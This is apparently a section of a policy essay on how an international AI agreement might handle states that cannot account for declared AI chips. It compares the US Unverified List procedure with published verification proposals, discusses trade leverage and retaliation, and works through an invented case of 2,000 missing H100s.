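*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for agreements that even rival states might sign. The layers are security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A complete version of any one layer could in principle verify compliance, so a cheat would have to get past all of them. The technical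 layers still need a lot of research, but governments could set up whistleblower programs fairly soon.

Baker and colleagues also come closest to a duty to explain. If inspectors found something ambiguous, they would first ask for clarification. They could then investigate the site or company, and then ask for more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, they could demand that the party switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. The other members could also impose part of a penalty before they had proof, which would deter a party from cheating through a series of small violations, each too ambiguous to punish.

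Other proposals use the loss of trade as a penalty or an incentive. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), chip makers would report their production and sales to an international registry, and those that failed to comply could lose export privileges. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" with a registry and random audits. Its members would restrict the supply of the best chips to countries outside the agreement.

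None of these works proposes the Unverified List as a model, and apparently no other published work does either. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties that are similar in spirit, but they do not specify how large the penalties should be or how a party would get them lifted.

### The argument

The case for using the US mechanism as a precedent rests on four premises:

1. A party that cannot account for controlled hardware gives others a reason to restrict it, even without proof that it broke the agreement.
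2. Restriction works because the authority controls something the party needs.
3. The members of an agreement could control something comparable.
4. States would accept the procedure as fair enough to stay in it.

If all four are true, the members could restrict a government that was unable to explain its missing chips, without first proving that it had cheated.

### Missing chips as a reason for restriction

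As in the earlier example of 2,000 companies, a failed explanation can justify a mild restriction if the possible harm is large enough, even when the party has probably not diverted anything. For chips, the harm depends on how many are missing. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 2,000 H100s perform:

10^15 × 0.4 × 2,000 = 8 × 10^17 operations per second

Two thousand missing chips would need about 145 days to perform 10^25 operations, the amount of training computation above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk. Twenty would need about 40 years. A shortage of 2,000 chips is therefore worth asking about, but a shortage of 20 probably isn't.

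The premise is weaker if each state declares its own chips, because the state then sets the baseline it is checked against. When BIS asks a distributor about 100 servers, it gets that number from the American manufacturer's shipping records, not from the distributor. A state that wants a secret data center can leave that data center's chips out of its declaration, and every later count will match. A state that comes up 2,000 chips short may have declared everything honestly and then kept poor records. If members rely only on each other's declarations, neither a shortage nor a perfect count is strong evidence of whether a state is cheating.

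Inspectors could build a better baseline from records kept by others. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests comparing the registry with factory output logs, customs and shipping documents, and the purchases of large computing companies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes inspections and continuous monitoring of chip factories, which would cover chips that a state produces for itself. Neither method helps much with chips that a state made or smuggled in before the agreement began, so members would have to start with an estimate of those chips that has a wide margin of error.

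Avellar and Grunewald point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s, partly because it relied so heavily on inspecting facilities one by one. The agency later began to consider a broad range of information about each state's nuclear capabilities.

Hendrycks and colleagues think satellite images can easily reveal undeclared data centers. Baker and colleagues warn that a state might hide or disperse them, and consider satellite images a less robust supplement to their six layers of verification. The more cautious view is more convincing for 2,000 chips, because that many H100s and their servers draw about 2.5 megawatts, which would not be unusual for a factory.

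The premise therefore holds only if somebody other than the state under inspection can say how many chips it ought to have.

### Leverage and retaliation

BIS's experience partly supports the second premise. BIS gained better access to companies in China after it threatened to restrict their American supplies, but the same threat achieved little in Russia, which had already lost most of that trade. Those restrictions also fell on companies, which, unlike governments, can rarely retaliate against the United States.

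In June 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce put ten American companies on its export control list and barred Chinese exporters from selling them dual-use goods, according to Xinhua's *China adds 10 U.S. entities to export control list* (2026). The companies included drone makers and the rare-earth producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. A ministry spokesperson explained that China was responding to the US government adding more Chinese firms to its list of companies linked to the Chinese military. The ban also applies to people in other countries who might pass on dual-use goods originating in China, so it still covers the goods after they leave the country, much as the EAR do.

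The American list in that dispute was the Pentagon's, which restricts much less trade than the Entity List, so even a fairly mild listing can provoke a heavy response.

China has other measures that it could bring back quickly:

- It put 16 American entities on its export control list in April 2025 and has suspended those restrictions into January 2027 (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)).
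- It put 11 on its "unreliable entity list" the same month, which barred them from trade with China and from new investment there. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) reported a suspension for the same period.
- It has a rule against exporting dual-use items related to gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives January 27, 2027, as the end of that suspension.

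Both governments use such measures as bargaining chips, and the US Affiliates rule, which was meant to stop evasion, has become part of a trade truce. In November 2026, after senior officials held a video call, China extended its suspensions for two months and the United States extended its suspension of the rule (Ma, 2026, *China extends pause on US tariffs, unreliable entity list measures*).

The United States also seems to have held back listings that its own officials had approved. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that an interagency panel had approved adding the AI company DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. The Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) attributes the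 story to Reuters, which relied on two people familiar with the matter. A researcher quoted by Qi (2026) in *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* said the pause in new listings since October 2025 was by then the longest in more than a decade.

If these reports are right, the panel judged that the companies met the test for listing, and the government shelved the decision for reasons unrelated to the evidence against them. An AI agreement could not survive many decisions like this. If members could drop a restriction in exchange for a tariff cut, a state with missing chips would do better to offer a concession than to look for the chips.

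One reply is that this bargaining proves the restrictions hurt, because a government would not make concessions to remove harmless ones. Another is that China never consented to the US lists. The Global Times reported that China's foreign ministry accuses the United States of abusing the Entity List to contain Chinese companies. A state that had signed an agreement with a fixed consequence for missing chips, and had promised not to retaliate if that consequence was applied, would have less reason to complain.

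The state could still retaliate, because no promise would take away its control over gallium. The consequence would have to be mild enough that the state preferred it to a trade war but serious enough to make the state look for its chips, and few consequences may meet both conditions.

### What the members could withhold

The most obvious thing to withhold is further chip sales. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a shared list of controlled countries, under which exporters would in effect need a license from an international authority. It also acknowledges that the arrangement is hard to protect against a member that later decides to break it. If one large supplier keeps selling while the others stop, the others lose business and achieve very little.

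Even if every supplier cooperated, a state that already had 48,000 chips could keep using them. The threat of losing access to new chips would grow as its existing ones became outdated, but only if the state could not make its own replacements.

The United States would be especially hard to restrict because American companies design the leading chips. Other members control some things the United States needs. Hendrycks and colleagues note that Taiwan is central to the production of AI chips, and China's export rules cover materials that American manufacturers use. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its security and is unlikely to withhold chips because an inspector in Virginia could not account for 2,000 of them. China might be more willing to act, but Americans would probably see its restrictions as another move in the trade dispute.

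Baker and colleagues list other responses to a serious violation, including sanctions, loss of a share in the benefits of AI, and relaxing one's own compliance in return. They note that these would harm both sides. Relaxing compliance is the easiest to apply to a great power, since it doesn't depend on a supplier. If one state could not find 2,000 chips, its rival could stop reporting 2,000 of its own. But if the first state had only lost its records, this response would weaken the whole agreement over a clerical error.

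Sabotage is an even worse response to missing chips, because nobody knows where they are and an attack would probably hit the ones the state had declared. The threat of sabotage might still persuade a great power to admit inspectors in the first place.

A counting rule may work better. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) counts broken or surplus chips as working chips until its technical body certifies their destruction, and members could extend this rule to missing chips. If the agreement allowed each state 60,000 chips and inspectors found 48,000 of the 50,000 that one state had declared, the missing 2,000 would still count. The state could then add 10,000 chips rather than 12,000.

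This rule would apply to the United States just as it would to everyone else, and no supplier would have to enforce it at first. It would be a fairly small burden on an honest state. If a state ignored the limit and added 12,000 chips, inspectors could prove the violation. The other members would still need a way to respond, so the rule reduces the problem of leverage but doesn't solve it.

The third premise is therefore most plausible for states that import their chips. It is much less plausible for the United States, and it will become less plausible for China as its own chip production improves.

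### Whether states would accept the procedure

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes the rules, chooses whom to check, judges the answers and imposes the restrictions. When it extended the suspension of its Affiliates rule in November 2026, it did not have to invite public comment first. Foreign companies that want American goods must accept this arrangement, but a state can refuse to sign an agreement or withdraw from it.

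No American administration would agree to the US procedure if another country applied it to the United States, and other governments have no more reason to agree to it. If China applied it, a Chinese official would visit a data center in Texas and write a report that the US government would not see. A colleague in Beijing would then put the United States on a public list, and a third official would decide whether it could come off.

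Baker and colleagues explain that in nuclear inspection, by contrast, the IAEA checks compliance but leaves enforcement to states, mainly by reporting apparent violations to the UN Security Council. They also suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, and they cite arms-control research in favor of a permanent commission where experts from each side can settle ambiguous cases. These safeguards would make a mistaken or malicious restriction less likely, but they would also make it easier for a powerful state to escape one, just as any permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against itself.

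The members could limit that problem by making small consequences automatic and requiring a vote only for large ones. For example, missing chips would automatically be counted as working chips, while stopping all deliveries would require a vote.

An agreement would be fairer than the US system in one respect, because a government that refused a check would itself bear the consequence. But most AI chips belong to companies, so a government would have to answer for those companies' records. It would need domestic laws that make data centers keep inventories, which the EAR do not require of most buyers. Baker and colleagues suggest judging a government partly by what it reports, since one that promptly reports a company's violation is probably not behind it, and one that fails to report something it should have noticed may be complicit.

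A state could also have good reasons for keeping inspectors out, since a data center may contain military secrets or an AI model worth billions of dollars. The strength of these reasons depends on what the inspectors want to know. Baker and colleagues consider information about who owns chips less sensitive than information about what the chips do, and note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. The draft treaty cites a similar precedent, a classified exchange of coordinates and site diagrams under the 1991 START I treaty. Asking a state for a count of its chips is not unreasonable, given that two hostile nuclear powers shared this information.

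Governments would find it much harder to accept checks on what the chips are used for. One solution is to run the tests on secure hardware that reveals only whether the state passed. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a more speculative version, in which an AI system examines the code on site and reports only a verdict. A government would have to trust that no rival had tampered with the hardware or the AI system. Baker and colleagues expect that, without substantial further research, cheaters could get around current technical methods.

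The fourth premise is false of the current US procedure. States might accept a version in which an independent body counted the chips, a separate panel judged disputes, and inspectors normally asked only how many chips a state had and where they were.

### An invented case: 2,000 missing chips

Suppose a state joins an agreement and declares 50,000 H100s at 12 sites. An inspectorate counts the chips. A separate panel of members decides disputes, but neither the inspected state nor its accuser may vote. As in the draft treaty, a state must give 14 days' notice before it moves chips, and broken chips still count until inspectors certify their destruction.

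In March 2028 the inspectors find only 48,000 chips. Ordinary breakdowns are unlikely to explain the difference. One American supercomputing center recorded a replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, the state would replace about 225 chips a year, so the 2,000 missing chips would be almost nine years' worth.

The missing chips count as working chips from the start. What happens next depends on the state's response.

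| | Lost records | Refusal on security grounds | Faked serial numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | The inspectorate, which sends the 2,000 serial numbers | The inspectorate, which also proposes another kind of check | The inspectorate, which reports the fakes to the panel |
| By when | Written answer in 30 days, evidence in 60 | Agreement on a substitute in 30 days, results in 60 | Access to all 12 sites in 7 days, full account in 60 |
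| What counts as an answer | Working chips, or good evidence of their destruction | A random sample of the chips, brought to a neutral place | The real chips, or proof of where they went |
| What follows if the answer fails | Deliveries of new chips fall by the number still missing | The panel may stop all new deliveries | The panel may stop all new deliveries and demand a pause at the sites involved |
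| How the state clears itself | It accounts for all but 250 chips | It completes the substitute check | It passes a full recount, identifies who was responsible and accepts two years of closer inspection |

If the inspectorate causes a delay, the deadlines move back by the same number of days.

**Lost records.** The state explains that a cloud company went bankrupt, that its buyers moved 1,300 chips to other sites without notice, and that its staff scrapped 700 broken ones without certification. Within 60 days the state finds the 1,300 chips, and inspectors switch on a sample to confirm their identity. Photographs and a recycling firm's records account for 500 of the scrapped chips, leaving 200 unaccounted for.

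The state did break the rules on notice and certification, but the penalty for admitting this has to be lighter than the consequences of staying silent, or the ministry will say nothing. The agreement in this example tolerates a gap of 0.5 percent, or 250 chips, so the state clears itself with 200 still unaccounted for. The tolerance has to cover the whole life of the agreement. If a state could lose 250 chips every year, 2,000 would be unaccounted for after eight years. The 200 chips therefore stay on the state's record and continue to count as working chips.

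**Refusal on security grounds.** The state says that all 2,000 chips are at a military base and that no foreigner may enter. This could easily be the response of the United States. The inspectorate picks 45 of the serial numbers at random, and the state has 48 hours to bring those chips to a neutral building. If the state no longer had 200 of the 2,000 chips, the chance that the sample would include at least one of them is:

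1 − 0.9^45 ≈ 0.99

If all 45 arrive and prove genuine, the state has shown that it very probably still has nearly all of the chips, but not that they were at the base, because it could have brought them from anywhere nearby. Their location doesn't matter if the agreement limits only the number of chips. It matters a great deal if the agreement limits what states may do with them, because 2,000 chips out of inspectors' sight could finish a large training run in five months. The members would have to decide in advance how many chips each state may keep for secret work.

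If the state also rejects the substitute, the members have to decide what the refusal means. Baker and colleagues say the members could either presume that the state has broken the main rule, as in nuclear nonproliferation, or treat the refusal as a procedural violation. The second is better here, because a state with an ordinary military secret and a state with a forbidden AI project might both refuse. The panel could then stop deliveries for noncooperation without declaring that the state had trained a forbidden model.

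Suppose the state announces that it has found the chips in a warehouse and shows the inspectors 250 servers with eight chips in each. The serial numbers are right, but the inspectors choose ten servers to switch on and none of them works, because they are replicas like those prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. The inspectors now have proof that somebody deceived them, rather than just a missing explanation, so an apology and better papers should not be enough to clear the state.

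The inspectors were lucky that they knew which chips to examine. If someone had scattered the same 2,000 fakes among the 50,000 chips before the first count, nothing would have seemed to be missing. Testing 20 chips at random would have had about a 56 percent chance of finding a fake, and testing 75 would have had about a 95 percent chance:

1 − 0.96^20 ≈ 0.56

1 − 0.96^75 ≈ 0.95

The panel still has to find out who made the replicas. A data-center owner may have sold the real chips and deceived its own government as well. If the government helps investigate, opens its customs files and prosecutes the owner, the panel can lift most of the restrictions even if some of the chips are never found. The missing chips continue to count. If officials took part in the fraud, the panel has reason to doubt the state's other declarations too, and should require at least a recount of all 12 sites.

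### What carries over from the US system

An agreement could keep the sequence of a request, an account, a judgment and a limited consequence. It could also keep the distinction between the Unverified List (UVL) and the Entity List, so that a state with poor records faced milder consequences than one that lied or kept inspectors out. It could borrow from the UVL statement by requiring a state that wanted more chips after a failed count to first promise to cooperate with checks on the chips it already had. The inspectorate, like BIS, should have to lift the mild restrictions once it had verified the state.

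Other features would have to change.

| Feature | In the US system | In an agreement between states |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The seller's shipping records | Records from chip factories, customs and buyers, as well as the state's own declaration |
| Judge | BIS alone, or a committee of US departments | A panel separate from the inspectors, without the parties to the dispute |
| Standard | Whether BIS could complete the check "satisfactorily" | A stated number of chips that may remain unexplained |
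| Reasons | Often missing or brief | Written reasons and a chance to reply before any serious restriction |
| Delays by the inspectors | No deadline for a new check | Deadlines stop, and restrictions lapse if the inspectors do not act |
| Removal | Unanimous vote for the Entity List | Majority vote, so that one rival cannot block it |
| Bargaining | The government can delay or suspend restrictions | Small consequences follow automatically, and members may not trade them for other concessions |

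The last change would be the hardest to enforce. Even if the agreement banned bargaining, two large states could settle a dispute privately and tell their representatives on the panel how to vote.
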